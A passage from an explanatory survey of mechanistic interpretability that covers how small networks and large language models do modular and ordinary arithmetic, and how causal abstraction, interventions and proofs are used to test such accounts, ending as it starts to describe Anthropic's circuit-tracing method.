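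He and colleagues also worked out what all the neurons produce together. Suppose there are N neurons for each frequency, all with the same strength a. Then

score(j) = (aN/2) × { −1 + (p/2) δ(j, x + y) + (p/4) [ δ(j, 2x) + δ(j, 2y) ] }

where δ is 1 if the two numbers in its parentheses are equal modulo p, and 0 otherwise. For 3 + 5 modulo 23, the expression in curly brackets is 10.5 for the right answer, 8. It is 4.75 for 6 and for 10, which are twice 3 and twice 5, and −1 for the other 20 candidates.

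The false peaks at 2x and 2y come from the factor cos²(ω(x − y)/2), which contains a wave in x − y. Multiplying this wave by the wave in x + y produces waves that peak at 2x and 2y. The right answer's logit is still aNp/8 higher than those at the false peaks, so the softmax gives it nearly all the probability once the weights are large enough.

This formula is exact only for an idealised network whose neurons square their inputs, with perfectly balanced phases and the same number of neurons for each frequency. The real network uses ReLUs, and its 512 neurons can't be divided equally among 11 frequencies. The explanation therefore depends heavily on whether squaring is a fair substitute for the ReLU.

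### Replacing the ReLU after training

He and colleagues tested this by replacing the ReLU in the trained network with other functions, without changing any weights.

| Function in place of the ReLU | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| ReLU (original) | 1.000 |
| Absolute value of x | 1.000 |
| x² | 1.000 |
| x⁴ | 1.000 |
| eˣ | 1.000 |
| x | 0.041 |
| x³ | 0.036 |

Random guessing would give an accuracy of about 0.043, so the network lost its ability to add with x and x³ but kept it with x².

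The doubled phase explains the difference. The phases are spread evenly, so each neuron with phase φ has a counterpart with a phase close to φ + 180°. Half a turn reverses a wave, so the second neuron's input is the negative of the first's. Their output weights are the same, because twice 180° is a full turn. The two neurons' contributions therefore add up if the activation function is x², which removes the minus sign, and cancel if it is x³ or x, which keep it. A ReLU equals x/2 + |x|/2. The x/2 terms cancel across the network, while the |x|/2 terms add up.

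He and colleagues described the result as surprising and chose to analyse squaring because of it, so they didn't predict it. It is still good evidence for their account, which explains without further assumptions why x² works and x³ doesn't. If we knew only that the network adds correctly, or even that its weights are waves, we couldn't tell which functions could replace the ReLU.

There is some evidence that the same mechanism appears in networks that do more than add two numbers. *Assign and Add* (2026) studies a model trained on a more complicated arithmetic task, in which addition is one step. It finds that the inputs to one of the model's second-layer neurons almost perfectly match the theoretical pattern for frequency 11.

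### Clock and Pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, questioned whether networks trained on modular addition all use the same procedure. They named the procedure that Nanda and colleagues had described "Clock", and argued that it depends on attention to multiply the two inputs. They trained two transformers to add modulo 59, one with ordinary attention and one with constant attention, which can't multiply the inputs. Both learned the task perfectly, but the one with constant attention seemed to use a different procedure, which they called "Pizza".

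Pizza takes the midpoint between the two numbers' positions. On a 12-hour clock, the midpoint of 1 and 3 lies in the direction of 2, and so does the midpoint of 12 and 4. The midpoint of 10 and 6 lies on the opposite side, towards 8, but on the same line through the centre. All three pairs add up to 4 modulo 12, and every other pair with that sum also has its midpoint on this line. To find the answer, the network only has to work out which line the midpoint is on. The lines divide the clock face into slices, like a pizza. Since it doesn't matter which side of the centre the midpoint is on, the network needs absolute values, which ReLUs can easily compute, instead of products.

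With w = 2πk/59, the scores for a candidate c at a single frequency are

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor makes Pizza unreliable for numbers on opposite sides of the clock. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre of the clock, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10. On a clock with 59 numbers, no two are exactly opposite, but nearly opposite numbers produce a very weak signal. Other frequencies compensate, because numbers opposite each other on one face can be close together on another. When Zhong and colleagues left the constant-attention transformer with only one circle of numbers, it got 32.8% of pairs right. With three circles it got 91.4%. The transformer with ordinary attention needed only three circles to get every pair right.

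The network that He and colleagues studied also adds its two inputs before doing anything else. Their formula has the same factor, but squared, because they assumed squaring. The false peaks at 2x and 2y are therefore closely related to Pizza's weakness on opposite numbers.

Zhong and colleagues then varied the strength of attention continuously. Weak attention mostly led to Pizza and strong attention to Clock, and the switch to Clock required stronger attention in wider networks. But by a strict standard, only 34% of their one-layer transformers arranged the numbers in circles, and only 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers did. Some of the others arranged the numbers along a line or a more complicated curve, and Zhong and colleagues largely left unexplained how these networks add. Even for this simple task, a network can be accurate without using either Clock or Pizza.

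Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, challenged the distinction. In hundreds of trained networks, they looked at the inputs to all the neurons that shared a frequency. If attention had already computed the summed angle, as in Clock, these inputs would form a circle. In the networks with ordinary attention, they formed a filled disc instead, the shape that adding two positions produces. The inputs also formed a disc in a network that Zhong and colleagues had published as an example of Clock. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues concluded that Clock, as described, is possible in theory but doesn't arise in practice.

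A network that received the two numbers without first adding their embeddings did learn a different shape, a torus (the surface of a ring). But flattening the torus in a particular way produces the disc, so they consider the two shapes closely related. Their case against a separate Clock procedure is strong for what reaches the neurons. But Zhong and colleagues based their distinction on the final scores and how these respond to changes in the inputs, and networks with the same first step could still differ in those respects.

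### Rearrangements instead of numbers

Modular addition forms a group, which is a set of operations where doing one after another always amounts to a single operation in the set, and every operation can be undone by one in the set. The 120 ways to rearrange five objects also form a group. If networks combined rearrangements the same way they add numbers, the clock face would be one case of a much more general algorithm.

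Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, argued that they do. Any rotation can be written as a matrix, a square grid of numbers, and multiplying two of these matrices gives the matrix for one rotation followed by the other. Rearrangements can be written as matrices too. They proposed that a network converts both inputs to matrices and multiplies them, then scores each candidate answer by how close undoing that candidate would come to returning everything to its original place. Adding angles is a special case that uses two-by-two matrices.

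In Chughtai and colleagues' main network, two kinds of matrix accounted for 84.8% of the variance in the final scores. The kinds a network used varied between training runs, so the researchers concluded that interpreting a single network isn't enough to know in detail how others work.

*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) explained the same sort of network differently. In its account, the neurons divide the rearrangements into sets called cosets, such as all those that move the third object to first place. A neuron's two inputs cancel if the combined rearrangement belongs to that neuron's set. Otherwise, the neuron can become active and raise the scores of the candidates outside the set. With enough neurons, only one candidate has a high score.

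In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found that both papers had described individual neurons correctly but had not fully explained how the neurons work together. They showed that the weights of related neurons come from a small set of points, and that a rearrangement only swaps these points with each other. For one kind of matrix, the set consists of five evenly spaced points on a sphere in four dimensions. A complete circuit needs one neuron for every ordered pair of these points, or at least 25 in total.

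This explained why networks learn that kind of matrix much more often than another kind of the same size, a difference that had puzzled researchers. The other kind needs at least ten points and therefore 100 neurons.

Even so, Wu and colleagues say they understand only about half of the networks they examined. They trained 100 networks and used their explanation to calculate a guaranteed minimum accuracy for each from its weights. The guarantee was at least 95% for 45 networks, but close to zero for about half. Some of these visibly departed from the explanation, for instance because they lacked neurons for certain pairs of points. Every network they examined, including those they couldn't explain, showed the patterns reported in the two earlier papers. A pattern can therefore be common to many networks without being enough to reconstruct the procedure.

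### Whether the networks share an algorithm

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, proposed a single description that covers Clock, Pizza and cosets. It comes from the Chinese Remainder Theorem, an old method for identifying a number from its remainders. For example, several numbers from 0 to 90 leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 7, and several leave a remainder of 10 when divided by 13, but only the number 10 does both.

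The theorem applies when the modulus is a product of numbers with no common factors, such as 7 × 13. Most of the networks in this section use a prime modulus, which can't be split this way. McCracken and colleagues argue that networks do something similar with approximate conditions. The neurons for one frequency are active for answers that lie close together on that frequency's clock face. In the example modulo 7, the only answer favoured by all three clock faces is 1. The face with k = 1 favours 0, 1 and 2, the one with k = 2 favours 1, 4 and 5, and the one with k = 3 favours 1, 3 and 6.

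This explains why a network can work with so few frequencies. McCracken and colleagues proved that the number needed to give the right answer a reasonable lead grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. By their formula, when the modulus is 113, four randomly chosen frequencies are enough to give a lead of more than 0.4 at least half the time. For a modulus 100 times as large, eight are enough. In the networks they trained with many different moduli, the number of frequencies also grew roughly logarithmically.

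The number of frequencies doesn't grow that way in every network. Networks with a single layer of neurons and no trainable embedding learn all the available frequencies, and He and colleagues' network learned all 11. Adding a trainable embedding or a second layer greatly reduces the number. Nanda and colleagues' transformer, which had an embedding, used five of 56. McCracken and colleagues discovered how to cause this reduction, but they don't know why it happens or how many neurons each frequency needs.

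They tested their description on networks with one to four layers, replacing the neurons' inputs with fitted waves. Accuracy stayed at 100% under a wide range of training settings, although the later layers of transformers needed a more complicated formula than the first. They suggest that approximate cosets will explain networks trained on any group, but they haven't tested groups between the extremes of modular addition and rearrangements.

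Part of the agreement comes from describing the networks in less detail. McCracken and colleagues present their algorithm as a template that different networks can carry out in different ways, so whether two networks use the same algorithm depends on how much detail its definition includes. The template is enough to estimate how many frequencies a network needs for a larger modulus. Predicting which sums the network will get wrong after losing most of its circles also requires knowing whether its scores contain Pizza's extra factor.

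### Multiplication and the order of the numbers

Small transformers can also learn to multiply modulo 113, but for some time their weights looked much harder to read than those for addition. Researchers found all the frequencies in similar amounts instead of a few strong ones, which suggested that multiplication used a more complicated procedure. Nguyen (2026), in *The Discrete-Log Clock*, showed that researchers had been looking at the numbers in the wrong order.

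Modulo 7, the powers of 3 are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5, after which they repeat. If we place the numbers around a clock face in this order, 3 is one step from the start and 5 is five steps from it. To multiply them, we add the steps. Six steps make a full turn back to 1, which matches the remainder when 3 × 5 = 15 is divided by 7. The number of steps is called the discrete logarithm, and it turns multiplication into addition just as ordinary logarithms do. The clock leaves out 0 because it isn't a power of 3. Modulo 113, the powers of 3 also produce every number except 0.

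Nguyen used the same architecture and training settings as Nanda and colleagues, and applied the Fourier transform to the trained embedding twice, once with the numbers in their usual order and once in the order of the powers of 3. The Gini coefficient, which measures how unevenly strength is distributed across the frequencies, is 0 if all are equally strong and close to 1 if a few dominate. It was 0.07 in the usual order and 0.58 in the new one, where four frequencies stood out. Of the 512 neurons, 496 had more than 85% of their activity at a single frequency in the new order, compared with none in the usual order.

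The network therefore appears to multiply by adding on a clock face with the numbers in a different order. Nguyen found similar patterns for ten primes between 59 and 113, and in about 80% of training runs modulo 113 that differed only in their random starting weights. The evidence comes from patterns in the weights and activations. Nguyen didn't report removing frequencies to see whether multiplication failed, as Nanda and colleagues had done for addition, so the evidence that the network relies on these patterns is weaker here.

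The reordering changed only how a person looked at the network's weights. Nguyen knew which order to try because the task was multiplication modulo a prime, and mathematicians have long known that discrete logarithms turn it into addition. Someone with the same weights who didn't know the task would have had little reason to try that order, and might have concluded that the network had no simple procedure.

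## How to tell whether an account of the inner logic is true

Nguyen's account of multiplication is based on patterns in the weights, but a network may contain a pattern without using it. Researchers therefore also test accounts by changing a value inside the running network (an intervention) and checking whether the output changes as the account predicts.

### Why the right outputs are not enough

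Suppose a network adds three whole numbers from 0 to 9, called x, y and z. It might add x and y first and then z, or y and z first and then x. Both orders give the same sum, so the outputs can't establish which one the network uses, or whether an account of its steps has what Ayonrinde and Jaburi call explanatory faithfulness.

One way to look for intermediate steps is to train a probe, a small separate model that predicts some quantity, such as x + y, from the network's activations. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain enough information to work out x + y, but the network may not use that information. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, constructed a simple network in which a probe finds information that has no effect on the output, and another in which Integrated Gradients can't distinguish between two parts that do different jobs.

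### Removing a part or copying in a value

The simplest intervention removes part of a network, usually by setting its activations to zero or to their average over many inputs. If the network then fails at a task, the part was necessary for it. Researchers can also leave one part alone and replace the activations everywhere else. If the network still succeeds, that part is sufficient. Barez and colleagues express both as fractions of the network's normal performance:

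necessity = 1 − (performance without the part / normal performance)

sufficiency = performance with only the part / normal performance

Nanda and colleagues ran both kinds of test on the frequencies of the clock-face algorithm. Results are usually less clear in larger models. Barez and colleagues write that circuits are rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once, and typically explain 60% to 80% of the variance in behaviour. One reason is that networks often have several routes to the same answer. If one part is removed and another route makes up for it, the removal does little damage, and the part looks less important than it is.

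Researchers also learn little about what a part represents by removing it. In the adding network, zeroing a neuron that holds x + y would usually make the answer wrong, but so would zeroing one that holds y + z. An interchange intervention can distinguish these cases. Researchers run the network on one input, the source, and record the activation at some location. They then run it on another input, the base, replace the activation at that location with the recorded one, and let the rest of the network run.

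Geiger and colleagues use 1, 2, 3 as the base and 4, 5, 6 as the source. If the location holds x + y, the pasted value is 9, so the network adds the base's 3 and outputs 12 instead of 6.

An output of 12 would be weak evidence, though, because each number in this source is 3 larger than its counterpart in the base, so swapping in any two of them adds 6 to the total. A source of 4, 7, 9 is more informative.

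| What the location holds | Output with source 4, 5, 6 | Output with source 4, 7, 9 |
|---|---|---|
| x + y | 12 | 14 |
| y + z | 12 | 17 |
| x + z | 12 | 15 |
| x + y + z | 15 | 20 |

The full test avoids this problem by requiring a match for every pair of base and source inputs. A thousand possible inputs give a million pairs. For larger tasks, researchers test a sample of pairs and report the interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps that produce the output the account predicts.

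### Causal abstraction

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling et al., 2023) defines exactly what it takes for an algorithm to describe a network's inner workings. It treats the algorithm and the network as causal models, which are sets of variables, each with a rule that computes its value from other variables. The network's variables are its inputs, activations and outputs, while the algorithm's might include S, the sum of x and y.

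An alignment connects the two models in two ways:

- It assigns each of the algorithm's variables its own set of network variables. These sets can't overlap, and some network variables may belong to none of them.
- It gives a function for each set that turns the values in the set into a value of the algorithm's variable.

Together, these functions turn a state of the network into a state of the algorithm. This combined function is τ (tau). It also determines which intervention on the algorithm, if any, corresponds to a given intervention i on the network. That counterpart is ω(i). The algorithm is a constructive abstraction of the network if

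τ(state of the network after i) = state of the algorithm after ω(i)

for every intervention i that has a counterpart. In other words, we can intervene on the network and translate the result, or translate the intervention and run the algorithm, and we will get the same answer. Choosing an input counts as an intervention too, so the ordinary outputs also have to match.

For a small example, take an adding network with two neurons between its inputs and its output:

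u = x + y + 2z

v = x + y

output = (u + v) / 2

The proposed algorithm computes S = x + y, keeps z as a second variable w, and outputs S + w. Aligning S with neuron v fails, even though v always equals x + y and a probe would read the sum from it perfectly. With the base 1, 2, 3, u is 9 and v is 3. The source 4, 7, 9 makes v equal to 11. If we paste 11 into v, the network outputs (9 + 11) / 2 = 10, but the algorithm gives 11 + 3 = 14. The outputs differ because u also contains x + y, and the swap left u unchanged.

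We can describe the same two activations with different coordinates, s = v and t = (u − v) / 2. Then s is always x + y, t is always z, and the output is s + t. Setting s to 11 while keeping t at 3 means changing v to 11 and u to 17, and the network now outputs 14. This works for every pair of inputs. The network does use x + y as an intermediate step, but it spreads the result over both neurons.

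*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) calls such a change of coordinates a translation. Under its definition, a network implements an algorithm if the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of the network after some permitted translation. Trained networks usually need a translation because gradient descent tends to spread information over many neurons.

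In one example, a network is trained to decide whether two pairs of objects are alike, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or in neither. A natural algorithm checks each pair separately and then compares the two results. Researchers found no sets of neurons that corresponded to these steps, but they found the steps when they rotated the coordinates of a layer.

Language models often match an algorithm only partly. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) studies GPT-2 small, an early language model, after training it to add three numbers from 1 to 10. Between layers 5 and 11, all the accounts in which the model has added just two of the numbers have intermediate accuracy. This suggests that the model moves gradually from the separate numbers to their total, rather than finishing one addition before starting the next.

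A partial match can still distinguish one network from another. Geiger and colleagues (2021) trained two networks to judge how pairs of sentences with words such as "every" and "no" are logically related. One, based on the language model BERT, was right 88% of the time on new examples and approximately matched an algorithm that compares the sentences phrase by phrase. The other was right 46% of the time and showed none of the algorithm's structure.

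### The uniqueness problem

More than one algorithm can pass the test. In a third adding network, three neurons copy x, y and z, and the output neuron adds them all at once. We can match S to the first two neurons and take their sum as its value. Pasting in both neurons' values from the source 4, 7, 9 then gives 4 + 7 + 3 = 14, which matches the output of the algorithm that adds x and y first. If we group the second and third neurons instead, the algorithm that adds y and z first also passes. By the definition above, both algorithms are exact constructive abstractions of this network.

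The general argument has three premises. The first is that an account of a network's logic specifies which steps the network carries out and where. The second is that two equally detailed accounts can't both be true if they give different steps, or the same steps in different places. The third is that many conflicting accounts pass the available tests. If all three hold, passing the tests doesn't show that an account is true.

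The copying network casts some doubt on the second premise. Its output depends on x and y only through their sum, and the same is true of y and z. If the two accounts make only these claims, both are correct. They conflict only if we also take them to describe the order of the additions, and the network has no such order.

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence for the third premise. Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are many ways to build XOR from simpler logic gates. One is to check that at least one input is 1 and that the inputs aren't both 1. Another is to check whether the first input is 1 and the second isn't, check whether the second is 1 and the first isn't, and output 1 if either is true.

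The network was small enough for Méloux and colleagues to search its parts exhaustively, and they found 85 circuits that each computed XOR perfectly on their own. On average, each circuit allowed 535.8 different interpretations of its neurons as logic gates, for a total of about 45,500 accounts. They also started from two candidate algorithms and looked for neurons that matched their steps. They found 159 matches with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including some for each algorithm.

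Larger networks allowed even more accounts. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number rose from 38 to 910,000 in the searches that started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 in those that started from algorithms. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one match with an algorithm, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of accounts, at least up to four gates. Preferring the simplest account still left more than one.

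The circuit counts are high partly because the test is weak. A circuit may compute XOR when researchers delete the rest of the network, even though the complete network doesn't rely on that circuit. Méloux and colleagues suggest also checking that the excluded parts have little effect. The 159 matches are harder to dismiss because they passed interchange interventions on the complete network.

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if researchers allow any translation at all, then under certain assumptions every algorithm for a task matches every network that solves it. The proof assumes that the possible inputs are countable, as texts are, that each layer preserves all the information about the input and can produce every output, and that the algorithm's steps fit into the network's layers in the right order. The theorem covers interventions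 that paste in values the network or algorithm could produce from actual inputs.

If a layer preserves all the information about the input, a complicated enough translation can calculate any quantity from it, whether or not the network computes that quantity. After a swap, the translation can supply a state that makes the rest of the network produce whatever output the algorithm requires. The translation is then performing the computation that the account attributes to the network. The theorem doesn't apply to the network with neurons u and v, because they don't preserve all the information about the input. The inputs 1, 2, 3 and 2, 1, 3 produce the same u and v but have different values of y + z, so no translation can recover y + z from u and v.

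Sutter and colleagues also found such translations in practice, by training a second, invertible neural network to translate. On the task with two pairs of objects, they reached an accuracy of over 80% with a network whose weights were still random. They also tested Pythia, a family of language models, on sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other and the model has to name the recipient. The algorithm they tested first determines the order of the names and then chooses between them. It perfectly matched models of every size they tried, even when the weights were random. An untrained model can't do this task, so the match can't be evidence of how the model does it.

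### Replies to the uniqueness problem

Philosophers faced a similar problem with an early definition of computation, which said that a physical system carries out a computation if some mapping connects the system's states to the computation's states. Critics argued that such mappings are too easy to find. Geiger, Harding and Icard reply that a claim about implementation makes sense only if we specify which mappings are allowed. Most researchers allow only linear ones, such as rotations, which can't do much computation themselves. In Sutter and colleagues' experiments, the accuracy of linear mappings followed the language model's progress during training much more closely than the accuracy of nonlinear mappings did.

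The restriction needs a justification, since networks might store some quantities in other ways. Geiger, Harding and Icard knew of no example in a large language model, but they cite small networks trained to repeat sequences, which use the size of an activation pattern to record a symbol's position. A linear search would miss a quantity stored this way. Linear translations aren't completely safe either. Sutter and colleagues found that they sometimes scored higher on the task than the network itself, which suggests that they too had learned part of the task.

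Restricting translations doesn't make accounts unique either. Méloux and colleagues matched algorithms directly to neurons, with no translation, and still found 159 matches. The copying network could also pass both tests without a translation.

Another reply is to require that an account also hold for new kinds of input. When Sutter and colleagues trained a translation on sentences with some names and tested it on sentences with different names, its accuracy was low. This seems a good way to expose translations that have memorized their examples. OpenAI's researchers ran a similar test when they used the bracket circuit to predict mistakes on long lists. But testing on new kinds of input can't help much with XOR, which has only four possible inputs apart from noise, or with the copying network, where both algorithms are right about every input.

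A third possibility is that many of the rival accounts are really the same. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, count two interpretations as equivalent if every model that implements one also implements the other. For example, saying that a network records "the objects match" is equivalent to saying that it records "the objects differ" with the values reversed.

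The accounts of the copying network remain distinct by this standard. The network with neurons u and v implements the algorithm that adds x and y first, but it can't implement the one that adds y and z first. Méloux and colleagues had already excluded accounts that differed only by swapping 0 and 1. Counting equivalent accounts as one is reasonable, but there is little reason to expect it to reduce 45,500 accounts to one.

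Sun and Toneva mainly want to find out whether two models share an interpretation without having to know what it is. They make a variant of each model by changing parts that don't affect the task, and check whether each model's activations are closer to those of its variant than to those of the other model. The score is 0 if the variant is always closer, and 1 if the variant and the other model are equally likely to be closer.

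They tested this on six hand-coded procedures for checking whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the procedures sort the list, and two look for duplicates by counting. With 100 variants of each, the average score was 0.43 among the sorting procedures but 0.01 between sorting and counting. They also compared GPT-2 and Pythia models on naming the recipient. Earlier research had found different circuits in the two families, and the scores were consistent with this, averaging 0.73 and 0.92 within the families and 0.13 between them.

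For the language models, the method depends on knowing which parts don't matter. Sun and Toneva took this information from published circuits, so an error in those circuits could affect the scores.

Finally, Méloux and colleagues consider whether an account needs to be unique. Physicists use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions. Similarly, someone who only wants to predict or control a network may be content with any account that lets them do so. This is reasonable for engineers, but it leaves open which steps the network carries out.

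### Proofs about accuracy

Interventions usually test only a sample of cases, whereas a proof can cover every input. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) proposed judging an account by whether it shortens a proof about the model's accuracy. They trained small transformers to output the largest of K numbers, using 151 random seeds and four values of K, and devised 102 computer-assisted strategies for proving lower bounds on a model's accuracy.

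In principle, we can always prove how accurate a model is by running it on every possible list and counting the correct answers. For four numbers between 0 and 99, that takes 100 million runs. It gives the exact accuracy but, like the lookup table for addition, no understanding. Suppose we know that a model attends most to the largest number and then copies it. A proof could then cover many lists at once by showing from the weights that the model outputs the largest number whenever it exceeds the others by a certain margin.

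Proofs like this save work by replacing exact calculations with worst-case estimates, so the accuracy they guarantee may be well below the model's real accuracy. Gross and colleagues found that shorter proofs seemed to require and provide more understanding of the model. They also found that the guarantees were closer to the real accuracy when the understanding behind them was more faithful.

This is a stricter standard than having a plausible explanation of the weights. If the account is that the model always attends to the largest number, and it doesn't, the proof will fail or guarantee very little. But even a nearly correct account can produce a weak guarantee, because trained weights rarely fit a simple description exactly, and the errors often have no pattern that a proof could use. The proof then has to allow for all of them pushing towards the wrong answer. Gross and colleagues identify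 the way these errors compound as a key obstacle.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues later also deduced behaviour from weights, calculating guarantees for networks that combine rearrangements. For about half of the networks, the guarantee was near zero. This doesn't by itself show that the account is false, since the proof may have been too cautious. But some of these networks visibly departed from the account, which tests of accuracy alone wouldn't have shown.

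A proof establishes a fact about outputs, so it doesn't solve the uniqueness problem. We could prove that the copying network adds correctly by grouping x with y or by grouping y with z, and the two proofs would be equally short.

### Proposed standards for evaluation

Researchers who study different parts of a model often measure success in ways that can't be compared. Barez and colleagues add that published results tend to feature examples chosen because the method worked, and to leave out failures and comparisons with simpler methods. They propose evaluating every account on five dimensions.

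| Dimension | What it covers | Example of a measure |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution faithfulness | Whether the importance a method assigns to each part matches the effect of changing that part | Correlation between the assigned scores and the measured effects |
| Completeness | How much of the behaviour the identified parts explain | Share of inputs on which changing the parts has a noticeable effect |
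| Stability | Whether the findings survive changes that shouldn't matter | Agreement between random seeds, or between rewordings of a prompt |
| Causal validity | Whether the parts are necessary, sufficient and specific to the behaviour | Loss of performance without the parts, compared with removing random parts of the same size |
| Human interpretability | Whether the explanation helps people | Improvement in people's predictions of what the model will do on new inputs |

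An account can do well on one dimension and badly on another. For instance, a part that every task needs will pass a test of necessity, but it isn't specific to any of them. Removing almost any large piece of a network does some damage, so comparing the part with random parts of the same size also guards against a misleading result. Nguyen's account of multiplication does better on stability than on causal validity.

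None of the five dimensions directly covers whether a rival account would score equally well. Stability comes closest, but a search method could find the same account every time just because it always searches the same way. Given the results of Méloux and colleagues, it would make sense to add a search for rivals, at least for networks small enough to allow one.

Barez and colleagues describe the framework as a starting point. They acknowledge that other measures might suit some cases better and that thresholds for success may lack a theoretical basis. Measuring all five dimensions could also take too many resources for large studies, especially since the fifth requires experiments with people.

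## Large language models and the question of whether there is a simple logic to find

Interventions can only test an account that somebody has proposed. For small networks, researchers have proposed some very short accounts, such as the clock-face procedure, which can be stated in a few lines. A large language model has billions of weights and does many unrelated things, so it may have no logic that anyone could state so briefly.

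Addition is a good place to look for a simple logic, because there are only 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99, and the method taught in school is a short procedure for computing them. A model trained on ordinary text may not use a short procedure, though, and researchers who looked inside such models have given three different answers about whether they do.

### Thousands of narrow rules

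Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied four models with published weights: Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. Their prompts, such as "226 − 68 =", covered all four basic operations. In all four models, a small whole number is a single token, so the model doesn't receive the separate digits needed for the arithmetic method taught in school.

They used interchange interventions to find the parts that matter, measuring how each swap changed the probabilities of the two prompts' answers. In Llama3-8B, a few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the last position in the prompt, where blocks of neurons compute the answer. This circuit had a faithfulness of 0.96, meaning the right answer kept nearly all of its usual score when every other part was fixed at its average. About 200 neurons (1.5%) in each of the later layers were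 enough.

Many of these neurons follow a recognisable rule. One is most active on subtractions with answers between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of answers in that range. Another kind of rule applies when the first number is even. Nikankin and colleagues listed several types of rule and counted a neuron as following one if the prompts that most strongly activated it had more than 60% overlap with the prompts the rule covers. By this standard, 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation followed at least one rule.

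On this account, the model gets 226 − 68 right because many rules apply to the problem and each adds a little to the score for the answer 158. Nikankin and colleagues call the mechanism a "bag of heuristics". It has no fixed order of steps, but it isn't a memorised table of answers either.

They tested this by switching off all the neurons that followed one type of rule. Accuracy on the prompts covered by that rule fell from 95% by an average of 29 points, and accuracy on other prompts fell by less. Switching off the neurons whose rules applied to a particular prompt did much more damage than switching off the same number of neurons whose rules didn't apply. They also compared 50 prompts that the model got right with 50 that it got wrong. On the prompts it got wrong, slightly more neurons had rules that applied, but their combined push toward the right answer was weaker.

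The rules describe the neurons only approximately, since a neuron may not respond to some of the prompts its rule should cover and still pass the 60% test. People also chose the types of rule in advance, which Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge as a source of bias. The short list of types doesn't determine the model's answers. Predicting which sums the model gets wrong would require knowing the strengths of thousands of neurons.

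### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, described two of the same models differently. They tested GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. The models got 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% right, respectively.

They first examined how GPT-J represents a number. A Fourier transform of its activations for the numbers 0 to 360 showed strong waves that repeat every 2, 5 and 10 numbers. There was also a part that rises roughly in a straight line from 0 to 99. They added a wave with a period of 100, partly because it was strong and partly because people write numbers in base 10. The proposed representation of a number a consists of nine quantities:

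a, and cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

A fitted matrix turns these into activations. A point that moves around a circle while also moving along a line traces a helix, the shape of a coiled spring. This representation is a helix with four circles.

The circles can add in the same way as the clock faces for modular addition. For 36 + 59, the circle with period 10 has 36 at position 6 and 59 at position 9, and adding their angles gives position 5. The circle with period 100 gives 95. If all four circles counted equally and each scored a candidate answer by the cosine of the angle between it and the sum, 95 would score 4, 96 about 1.1 and 85 about 3.8. But 195 would also score 4, because all the circles repeat every hundred numbers. The straight-line part can distinguish 95 from 195.

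To check that GPT-J uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran the model on a sum with the wrong first number, such as 12 + 59 instead of 36 + 59. They then replaced the wrong number's activation with the helix's approximation of the right number's activation, and measured how much the score of the answer to the original sum rose.

| Replacement for the activation | Rise in the original answer's score |
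|---|---|
| The model's own activation for the right number | 8.34 |
| Helix | 7.21 |
| Circles without the straight line | 6.83 |
| The nine directions in which the activations vary most | 6.13 |
| Polynomial | 3.09 |

The helix recovered most of the effect, and a helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no comparable effect. The original helix did less well on dividing by 5, multiplying by 1.5 and solving x − a = 0. The nine directions of greatest variation worked better on these tasks, so the activations probably contain further structure.

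In GPT-J, attention heads mostly in layers 9 to 14 copy both helices to the last token. Neurons in layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and neurons in layers 19 to 27 turn it into scores for the possible answers. About 1% of the neurons were enough for the model to complete 80% of the prompts. When Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced these neurons' inputs with fitted waves, the model kept roughly 75% of its performance.

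Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that all three models use the Clock procedure that Nanda and colleagues found in a small transformer. The evidence is weakest for the central step. They showed that the models take in two helices and produce a third, but they couldn't isolate how the neurons combine the first two. They suspect the neurons use trigonometric identities. They also found less evidence for the helix of the sum in Llama3.1-8B than in the other models, and they acknowledge that Clock may be one of several methods working together.

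### How to trace one prompt through a model

Both of these studies began with a guess about what to look for. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes a method developed at Anthropic that needs less guesswork. The method produces an attribution graph, a diagram of the steps between one prompt and one output token.

The first step is to train a substitute for the model's neurons, because a typical neuron takes part in many unrelated computations. The substitute, a cross-layer transcoder, has far more units, called features, than the model has neurons, but only a few are active at a time. Each feature takes the model's activations at one layer as input and helps to reproduce the output of the neurons in that layer and later ones. Training reduces the reproduction error and penalises feature activity, so the features tend to respond to something specific. The largest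 transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024, has 30 million features. About 235 are active for each token, and the normalised error is 21.7%.

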